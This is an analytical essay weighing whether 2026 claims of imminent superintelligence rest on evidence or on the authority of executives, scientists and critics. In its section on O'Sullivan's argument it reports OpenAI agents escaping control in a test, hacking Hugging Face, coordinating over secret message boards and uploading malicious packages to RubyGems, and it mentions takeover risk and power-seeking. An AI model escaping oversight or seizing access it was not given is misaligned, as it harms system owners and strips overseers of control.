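# Do claims of imminent superintelligence rest on evidence or on the authority of those who make them?

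## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. During 2026, several leaders of frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, said it was a few years away, closer, or already here. Some eminent scientists outside those companies also expect it soon. Other scientists think it is decades away, and some critics call the expectation an article of faith, sustained by the money, status and access of those who hold it. Despite this disagreement, legislators have begun to act. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban the development of superintelligence, according to the news site Common Dreams.

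As of December 2026, AI can work unaided for hours on software tasks. It has found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used programs and, with one mathematician's guidance, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that by July Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company put into production. AI's physical skills lag behind. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, remarked in November that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026).

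### The words, and what they commit a speaker to

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most mental work, but definitions differ beyond that. OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs constant direction fails this test, however capable it is, while one that did most paid work better than people would pass even if it were worse at some tasks, such as writing novels. OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether manual work counts.

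Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers what he calls the Einstein test. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* describes it as limiting a frontier model's knowledge to what people knew in 1901 and seeing whether it would reach the discoveries that Albert Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, uses ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting legal briefs with no invented cases and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. By Marcus's own count in the summer of 2026, AI could do two or fewer of them. He made that count before the autumn's results in mathematics.

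The classic text on superintelligence is by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the definition covers "all" intellectual activities, a machine is not ultraintelligent if a gifted person can still beat it at even one. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a very similar definition from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to such work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has used the term far more loosely. In 2025 he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help with their goals, largely through devices such as smart glasses. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* objected that superintelligence in the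 accepted sense could automate all labour, whatever Zuckerberg was aiming for.

Good also reasoned from his definition that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. This term, too, has both a strict and a loose sense. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he said was not the same as a system updating its own code with complete autonomy. The larval version has begun, since engineers use AI to build AI, but it may not be new. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge,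 observes in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint.

"The singularity" is vaguer than any of these. It can mean the point after which people can no longer predict or control technology, a sense that Live Science traces to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. Others use it for Good's intelligence explosion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it for a merging of human and machine intelligence, which he expects around 2045.

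Suppose someone announces in December 2026 that superintelligence has arrived. If they mean that a machine outdoes the best people at some very hard mental task, the claim has been true since a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997. On Good's definition, it is false. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because the models do not keep learning from experience as a human colleague does. If the announcement means AGI in OpenAI's sense, nobody can settle whether it is true before deciding how to count work.

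### Direction, speed and scale

Most believers in imminent superintelligence hold a package of views. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, takes the package apart into three claims, and points out that each joins a view about direction to a view about speed and scale. Set out side by side, they look like this:

| Claim | Direction | Speed and scale |
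|---|---|---|
| Imminent self-improvement | AI does more and more of the work of building AI | Within a few years it does most of that work, and progress speeds up dramatically |
| Imminent superintelligence | AI outdoes people at a growing range of mental tasks | Soon afterwards it is far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every one |
| Imminent transformation | AI changes science and the economy deeply | A century of technological progress fits into a decade, or growth reaches rates without precedent |

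Automated research is supposed to produce superintelligence, and superintelligence is supposed to produce the transformation, so the uncertainty grows with each step. Someone who gave self-improvement a 70 per cent chance, and both later steps a 70 per cent chance if the one before happened, would give all three together about a 34 per cent chance.

People can also accept one part and reject another. In a lecture published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told machine-learning researchers to take recursive self-improvement seriously, but denied that any milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

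Williams leans towards scepticism. He argues that changes of this size and speed are rare, and that a claim that one is about to happen needs unusually strong evidence. Yet he knows of no decisive sceptical argument. He thinks the best ones show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual than believers expect. They do not undermine the predicted direction of change, and he thinks this matters enormously.

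He is right that it matters, but that does not settle the dispute over *imminent* superintelligence, because "imminent" is a claim about speed. Evidence that AI can do more each year supports the middle column of the table. Supporting the right column requires a further argument about rates and limits.

### What the leaders and scientists said in 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman on 23 March that AI had in effect already reached AGI. By the summer, according to The Week, he was dismissing talk of the singularity as "made up". The two statements are compatible if Huang defines AGI modestly and takes the singularity to be a runaway process. They are harder to reconcile if AGI means a machine that matches people at all mental work, since such a machine could presumably do AI research too.

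In May Hassabis closed the main presentation of Google's developer conference by saying that humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that by the singularity he means "the era that we're in". Under that definition the statement is true whatever happens, so it predicts nothing. His separate forecast that full AGI is very few years away can be tested against what happens.

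On 22 July, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". Three days later, the podcast Relentless released an interview in which Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI can now improve itself, but Altman's other statements do not fit that reading. He had earlier predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noted that just the month before, Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Someone who expects that is unlikely to believe that AI had already taken over the whole process in 2026, and Russell concluded that Altman did not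 believe it.

Marcus made the more basic complaint that, so far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the word. He believed that only he had asked them to. The complaint is fair to Musk and to Altman's podcast remark. It is less fair to Hassabis, who did offer a meaning, though an empty one, and Marcus himself called the "foothills" line safer. Marcus also forecasts that superintelligence will most likely not come this decade. That is also a claim about speed, and it needs support just as the executives' claims do.

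Most of the autumn's statements were warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Hinton set a deadline for legislators and Christiano described a risk, so neither would be proved wrong if superintelligence had not arrived by 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was similarly guarded in *AI #195*, writing that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down.

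On 22 November, Musk wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post reproduced in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. He named no model and gave no specific evidence. By contrast, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its share offering that autumn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193*. Anthropic had already written that definition into its safety policy, so readers can check the warning against it.

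### Four kinds of ground

People support such claims with measurement, extrapolation, theoretical argument and testimony. These are worth separating because they go wrong in different ways.

A measurement is a result on a stated task, under stated conditions, that someone else can repeat. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step is close to an ideal measurement. But each measurement covers only the tasks tested, and a claim of superintelligence is by definition about nearly all tasks.

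Extrapolation extends a measured trend beyond the data on the assumption that it continues. Williams, for instance, cites the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every three to four months since 2024. But a steady trend is not enough if it measures the wrong quantity. Shivam reports, citing Forbes, that the time between Anthropic's successive leading models fell from 444 days to 186, then to 73, and averaged about 60 during 2026. If that trend continued, the company would soon release a model every day, but this would mean little, because a company can give a new version number to an improvement of any size. The neuroscientist Anil Seth warns in Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so the sense of living at a critical moment is not evidence that the moment is critical.

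Theoretical arguments reason from premises about how things work, and most of those in this field are modeled on Good's. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of those activities, then the machine can design a better one. This does not establish the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" come, because the gains from each redesign may shrink. If each redesign brings half the gain of the one before, the total is never more than twice the first gain, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If each brings at least as much as the last, the total has no limit. Only observation can decide between these cases. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it cannot show that such a machine is near.

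Testimony is a claim that the listener accepts because of who makes it. Relying on it is respectable, and most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis is true do so on the word of others. Testimony deserves more weight when the speaker has seen something the listener has not, such as an unreleased model, or has a good record of forecasts, and less when the speaker stands to gain from being believed. Often a listener can trace testimony to a measurement or an argument, and should then judge that instead. If the listener can't, the speaker's standing is the only basis for accepting the claim.

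### One post, sorted

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, opens his X post of 22 November 2026 with the words "Superintelligence is arriving". Taken alone, that claim is testimony, but Wang goes on to give reasons, so it is worth separating the two.

Some of his sentences report documented results. OpenAI's model o3 began acing the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, in December 2024, and AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He also says that coding is "nearly solved" and that the models have gained powerful abilities in cybersecurity and in independent work. He gives no test or score for these claims in the passages that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* and other outlets quote.

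The core of the post is a theoretical argument. Wang reasons that the hardest contest problems demand more intellect than the daily work of engineers or business people. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" when models could solve the problems but still could not do the work. In his account, the models lacked context, know-how and practical connections to the task, and two years of effort supplied much of that. The Riemann hypothesis, he argues, is harder than the problems of almost any other field, so what still separates AI from surpassing people everywhere must be know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

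Wang extrapolates from the fact that models mastered contest mathematics before coding. He concludes that models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis "are clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). The trend he relies on has one completed instance, the step from contest mathematics to coding. That step took about two years, and it doesn't explain why Wang singles out the next twelve months as the time that will shape humanity's future.

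Much of the rest relies on personal authority. Wang writes as someone who has spent much of his life in mathematics and science. He mentions that he grew up in Los Alamos, and says that many physicists would call the discovery of the atomic bomb a "homework problem" beside the Riemann hypothesis, a comparison used in the headline of Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*. He also says that "most researchers" would agree that AI research demands far less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis did. He doesn't name any of these physicists or researchers, and he cites no survey of either group.

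Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports a more serious piece of testimony, Wang's view that the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. The head of a frontier laboratory might know this from unpublished work, which outsiders cannot check. But his testimony carries less weight because Meta's best model scored below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the time, so he was not speaking from inside the leading laboratory. The next day, in a message reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that leaders of other laboratories had said much the same, but he gave no further evidence.

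Two of his remarks belong in none of the four groups. His view that society should refuse a "handover" to AI is a value judgement, which no fact about AI could establish. He also fears that nobody could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans, but nobody has a unit for measuring such a difference.

Wang's conclusion about "every field" thus depends mainly on his theoretical argument, which assumes that problems in all fields lie on one scale of difficulty, so that a mind able to solve the hardest is intelligent enough to solve the rest. One test of this premise is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In *Grant Sanderson*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, a mathematics educator, three years earlier whether an AI that won gold there wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark,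 a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. AI has since won the gold, and Patel says that Sanderson was right. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* objects more generally that believers treat kinds of intelligence as interchangeable, as if enough of the kind that solves well-defined problems could substitute for every other kind.

A narrower version of Wang's argument avoids this objection. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. This argument does not depend on a single scale of intelligence, only on AI research being testable enough. Wang's conclusion also covers biology and economics, so he has to rely on experimentation in those fields,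 which he lists among the remaining gaps. A single experiment there can take years.

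## Why do critics call it an article of faith?

Critics who call imminent superintelligence an article of faith make at least three complaints, and different evidence would answer each. Some say the claim is false. The computer scientist Cal Newport says so in the title of *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), and Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, calls projections that AGI is near "widely off the mark". Others say believers have not made their case. In *The AGI Inquisition* (2026), Dwayne Monroe complains that believers treat a request for evidence as a lack of faith. A third group thinks people are asking the wrong question. The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect in October 2026 that the real objection is to how the industry has framed the debate, not to anyone's probability estimates.

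Critics who call the claim that superintelligence is imminent false need evidence of their own. Those who call it unsupported only have to examine the grounds that believers offer, though they have to look again whenever new results appear. Other critics reject the question itself. Laboratory results cannot refute them, but for the same reason they give no grounds for expecting superintelligence later rather than sooner. Several of the best-known essays make two or three of these objections at once.

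### A word with no fixed meaning

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people who offer them. Zuckerberg has said that he has no one-sentence definition. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit, which is precise but measures money instead of intelligence.

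The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, added in 2025 that people who predict AGI are as vague about when it will arrive as about what it is, which makes the claim hard to contest. According to the institute, when someone points out that current models make things up, a believer can reply that AGI will be a wholly new kind of system without that flaw. By that reasoning, no failure of today's AI counts as evidence against AGI, although believers still cite its successes as evidence that AGI is coming.

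"Superintelligence" is now used just as loosely. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to *Фантасты объяснили разницу в страхах перед ИИ в Китае и на Западе* (2026), a 72news.ru report on a New Scientist article. Under that usage, the term covers existing chatbots, including those that recommend restaurants.

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of one system that is supposed to know everything. Engineers can test a bridge because they know the load it must carry, but nobody can write an equivalent specification for a machine meant to do any task.

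These objections work well against anyone who announces AGI without defining it. Monroe notes that Huang and Altman both did something like this when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But a claim that contains a vague word can still be testable, because the speaker can always replace the word with a description.

In June 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. In the comments, readers tried to turn his views into a bet, and one argued that he should be willing to wager on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. The exchange exposed an ambiguity in the definition, since an AI can be intelligent enough to do a job for years before employers hand the job over. The event's failure to happen also does not prove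 a 25 per cent forecast wrong, so a fair test needs many such forecasts, about a quarter of which should come true. Readers could see these ordinary difficulties of forecasting only because Alexander had given a definition and a number.

Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), similarly divides the dispute into whether AI's current abilities are real, whether it will do much more, and whether it will do nearly everything better than people "within our natural lifetimes". The word AGI combines these questions. Even the broadest claim allows for a long wait, because a young reader could live another 70 years. Someone could therefore accept all three claims and still think that superintelligence is far from imminent.

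If "AGI" has no definite meaning, it is hard to also argue that predictions of its imminent arrival are false, because the denial is just as indefinite. Hanna and Bender write both that the term lacks a precise meaning and that it "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". To defend the second statement, they would have to choose a definition, and under the $100 billion definition, whether AGI is imminent would depend largely on sales.

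### Prophets, salvation and a date that moves

Critics were comparing ideas about superintelligence to religion before ChatGPT existed. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revisits a 2016 talk in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called fear of a self-improving AI "Religion 2.0", with immortality as the reward and a God that believers build themselves. In *Conjuring the End* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz observes that people who could credibly claim secret knowledge of humanity's future have long drawn power from it, and she counts today's technology investors among them. Hanna and Bender recall that Ilya Sutskever led office chants of "Feel the AGI!" when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. According to 72news.ru, Annalee Newitz likens superintelligence in New Scientist to an almighty God who governs through a class of priests. Will Douglas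 Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in MIT Technology Review in October 2025.

Critics also compare the forecasters to failed prophets, who tend to postpone the date. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine Noema, notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. He thinks a window of five to 20 years is convenient because it is near enough to justify huge investment now and far enough off that nobody has to answer for the forecast. That described many forecasts fairly when he wrote, but it fits the statements of 2026 less well. Altman has named 2030 and Musk says that superintelligence is here, so neither can rely on a distant date to avoid answering for his claim.

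Even if the resemblance is as close as these writers say, it lowers the probability of the claim only if false predictions take a religious form more often than true ones do. If, for example, 80 per cent of false predictions on this scale took that form and 60 per cent of true ones did, someone who initially gave superintelligence a 20 per cent chance should lower it to about 16 per cent after noticing the resemblance. These figures are invented, but the percentage for true predictions is unlikely to be near zero. If a machine far more capable than any human were about to appear, people would describe it in religious language because they have few other words for such a thing.

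A better way to use the resemblance is to count past cases. *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanity has heard many claims of this form, and a reader replied by asking what "this form" includes. If it includes only religious announcements that the world is about to change completely, the record is a long series of failures. If it also includes physicists' warnings in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, the record is mixed. Anyone using this argument has to say why AI belongs with the religious announcements, and the natural way to do so is to look at the evidence for the claim, so the argument ends up depending on that evidence. The count is also unfair to predictions of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record a success, though this problem does not apply to predictions of superhuman machines.

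Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024) calls the comparison with apocalyptic belief trite, because so many cultures have such beliefs. It identifies a more specific inheritance from Christianity, the idea that history is the perfecting of mind and that this perfection is inevitable or imminent. This point is more useful to a sceptic, because a person who holds that view of history would expect superintelligence regardless of the evidence. When a speaker calls superintelligence inevitable, a listener can therefore ask what supports the claim.

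China offers a rough comparison. The science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan told Newitz that Chinese tradition has no single all-powerful God, and that people there imagine AI as a tool, an official or a member of the family. He said their deepest fear is being late for another industrial revolution. His account supports the critics' view that inherited religion shapes how people picture advanced AI. But the Chinese version he describes, which has no god or judgement day, still includes the very large claim that AI will transform the economy.

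Gebru and Torres give the most detailed historical account in support of the religious reading. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements they see behind the pursuit of AGI. These include transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, and effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. They trace the movements' values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those building AGI evade accountability. Torres has called the resulting worldview a new secular religion.

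Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that atheists have long found purpose in trying to improve the world, and that there is nothing sinister in it. Brennan grants that the label picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. But it lumps together Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay causes deaths. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within 30 years. Even a damning history of these people's values doesn't settle that question, since eugenicists could still build AI that works.

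Cegłowski had a stronger reason for using the word religion. He called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", and a belief that no experiment can test does have to rest on something like faith. He was close to right in 2016, because there was no general-purpose AI to test the theories on. He would be wrong today, now that researchers can give AI agents a task and record whether they break the rules, or measure how long a task they can finish. These experiments test existing systems, so any conclusion about superintelligence is still an inference, but it is drawn from observations that people can check and argue about.

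The rest of the comparison concerns conduct. A believer who moves the date without admitting an error, or treats every question as an attack, gives listeners a reason to trust him less. Monroe says that prominent critics, many of them women, have faced a surge of online abuse, and he suspects that companies organised some of it, though he offers no proof. The abuse reflects badly on the people responsible, but it is not evidence about machines. Sceptics should be judged by their conduct too. Mowshowitz describes people who dismiss AI because a chatbot once sent them to a closed store, and who have not checked since.

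### An argument about corridors of power

O'Sullivan's main argument concerns the source of the belief. In his view it has little to do with any scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power". He does not number his steps, but set out as premises and a conclusion the argument is roughly this:

1. The idea of superintelligence came from Cold War theory and thought experiments, not from observing AI systems.
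2. Experts do not broadly agree that it is near, or that it is the most urgent problem with AI.
3. The people who proclaim it most loudly are building the technology, and gain money and authority from the story.
4. A well-funded movement carried the story into universities, companies and governments.
5. The belief has therefore spread because of power and not because of evidence.
6. A belief that spread in this way gives outsiders no reason to accept it.
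7. So forecasts of superintelligence are politics presented as prediction, and outsiders have no reason to accept them.

The first five are empirical claims. The sixth is a principle about what people should believe, which O'Sullivan needs but never states.

His history of the idea is largely sound. He follows it from von Neumann and Good to Yudkowsky's institute, and then to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he says contained no technical AI research. But he also calls the theorists' work "utterly disconnected from the actual development of AI systems", a judgement that is now out of date. One of the ideas he lists is instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any final goal will tend to seek power and resources. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.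 David Futrelle (2026) writes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, that a later investigation found about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack over secret message boards they had built. The agents sought access that nobody had given them, which is at least the sort of behaviour the theorists described long before they had a system to observe.

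The Week quotes two University of Sydney professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who instead call the incident a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and no sign of an "emerging superintelligence". Futrelle, who is far more alarmed, agrees that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. The hack is therefore evidence about how well companies control their systems, but it provides very little evidence about how soon those systems will surpass people.

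The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It found that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was good evidence that scientists had not reached a consensus in favour. But the question covered only one method and set no date, so a respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect AGI soon by another route. The survey also predates all the results of 2026.

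Those results have weakened another of the institute's objections. It dismissed FrontierMath and similar benchmarks because they measure only a narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions, which it considered a poor proxy for curing cancer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can find answers that examiners don't already have. But the objection about cancer still holds, because nobody can check a treatment line by line as they can a proof.

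O'Sullivan's description of the loudest speakers suited 2025, when he had Altman and Musk in mind. It does not fit Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, or Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic at 27. Ball points out that Coxon's warnings were not new, and complains that journalists hardly asked what they were based on and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. That is a good objection to relying on testimony, but it is hard to combine with the charge that the belief comes from the powerful, since Coxon was a junior researcher who had just given up his job.

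The movement in O'Sullivan's account is effective altruism, whose donors have paid for research on AI safety and whose members have taken posts in government. He documents some of those links, including on a British government taskforce. It is harder to establish whether money explains the spread of the belief or only helped it along. Ball observes that old warnings suddenly caught on, which suggests a cause other than new arguments. But Coxon resigned only weeks after the Hugging Face investigation, so the public had also just received new evidence, and one episode is not enough to separate the effect of that evidence from other causes.

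Even if O'Sullivan is right about all of this and the belief would have spread whether or not it was true, its popularity would not be evidence for or against it, and the measurements would still need explaining. It follows only that listeners should ignore how many important people expect superintelligence. That conclusion is useful but weaker than O'Sullivan's.

One part of his essay even counts in favour of the forecasts. He calls the prophecy self-fulfilling because it draws money and researchers towards AGI and leaves other approaches short of both. He means this as a criticism, and it is a fair answer to anyone who calls the outcome inevitable, since people could decide to spend the money elsewhere. But if belief in AGI does attract money and talent, it also makes the attempt more likely to succeed.

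### Present harms, and who benefits

Critics also object to the claim's effects. O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators, most of them in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. He argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these workers and makes the companies' leaders look like reluctant guardians of humanity. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warning that rules written for a "future fantasy" leave existing technology ungoverned.

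Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure that Trump announced in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year. The promised benefits are so large that almost any present sacrifice looks small beside them. The AI Now Institute points to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who defended the energy use of data centres by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

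In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021), Alexander answered an early version of this argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu. As Alexander reconstructed it, Acemoglu inferred from "AI is dangerous now" that "it can't be dangerous later", which does not follow. The critics of 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid that mistake. They argue that attention is limited and that focusing on distant dangers leaves less of it for present ones.

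Alexander addressed that version the next day in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*. He agreed that it could make sense, but asked whether people would accept the same reasoning elsewhere, such as from someone who told them to worry about something else instead of police brutality. Concern about one problem can take attention from a related one, or it can draw people to the whole subject. Researchers could study which of these happens by comparing laws, budgets and press coverage before and after warnings about superintelligence became common.

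O'Sullivan's evidence on this is thin. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its firmest duties on the developers of very large models. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, which by his own account does try to regulate present harms and devotes one section to risks from the most general models. These examples show where legislators put some of their effort, but to show that talk of superintelligence distracted them from present harms, he would need reason to think that warehouse workers would have been better protected without it.

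The claim that the story helps companies avoid regulation has also become weaker. It was plausible in 2025, when Congress was considering the ban on state laws. But in September 2026, Futrelle reports, Coxon's warning set off new demands in Washington for regulation, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. Marcus blames such warnings for speeding up AGI development, though he thinks the people who shouted that AGI was near wanted to slow it. The story has served both people who want to build faster and people who want to stop, so its usefulness to either side is weak evidence about whether it is true.

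Futrelle accepts much of the left's case against the companies but rejects the conclusion that the larger danger is a distraction. Besides Hugging Face, he lists RubyGems, a code repository used across the industry. The researchers who discovered the incident there say OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages. OpenAI called its agents' actions benign. The harm to the owners of those systems had already happened, and it came from behaviour that people worried about superintelligence had warned of. Like O'Sullivan, Futrelle wants aggressive regulation, but he wants it because he thinks the warnings are credible.

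O'Sullivan is right that citizens can settle some matters, such as whether a city's police may use facial recognition, without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence, says much the same of most AI policy under serious discussion in August 2026, including safety testing, audits and liability. He thinks expecting AI to become much more capable is enough to justify deciding on these. He disagrees with O'Sullivan about measures with serious downsides, such as a full international pause, where the date matters a great deal. Even there, they disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, because O'Sullivan himself proposes that developers prove their systems safe before releasing them and that treaties limit the most dangerous research.

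## Can money, status and access sustain a belief without evidence?

O'Sullivan describes how belief in superintelligence spread through influential circles, but says less about what would sustain it if the evidence never came. Sociologists have studied that question for more than 30 years, mostly in technologies other than AI.

### How a promise pays for itself

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described the basic mechanism in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable, and funders pay for work on it. The promise then becomes a requirement. Researchers owe their backers progress, managers set milestones, and rivals start similar projects for fear of being left behind. People now have jobs because of the promise, and any partial result they get supports a larger one. In this account, the process doesn't require anyone to lie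 or even to be wrong. In a 2006 review of this research, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues stressed that shared expectations coordinate people who otherwise have little to do with one another, such as scientists, investors and ministers.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) recounts that John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. They wanted a label that would cover their varied interests and appeal to a funder. They presented the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture", so they didn't have to defend it. But funding can also stop when results fall short. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised,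 and the government cut most of its support.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why hype about AGI might outlast ordinary product hype, which fades quickly because people soon find out whether the product works. "Deep hype", his own term, is over-promising about a transformation of civilisation at an undefined future date, so almost nobody can check the promise now. He draws on later work by van Lente to argue that vague technologies recover from disappointment more easily than narrow ones. For example, a company that fails to deliver general intelligence can change the application or the date, while one that fails to deliver a better insulin has little left to offer.

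Timing matters most to his argument because, like O'Sullivan, he thinks promoters gain from a date that is close but never too close. One of his examples is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Another is Altman, who wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. These are poor examples of promises that nobody can check, because Legg's date is two years off and three thousand days from Altman's post end in December 2032. The idea of deep hype better fits undated claims, such as the one by Ben Goertzel, who helped to coin the term AGI, that humans "will spread to the stars and roam the universe".

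The theory is also partly circular, because it assumes that belief in AGI lacks evidence and then explains how such a belief could survive. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction because it is "not technically feasible", but he supports this only by pointing out that researchers disagree about feasibility. He studied statements by AGI's promoters but did not compare them with statements by promoters of technologies that later worked, who may have sounded much the same.

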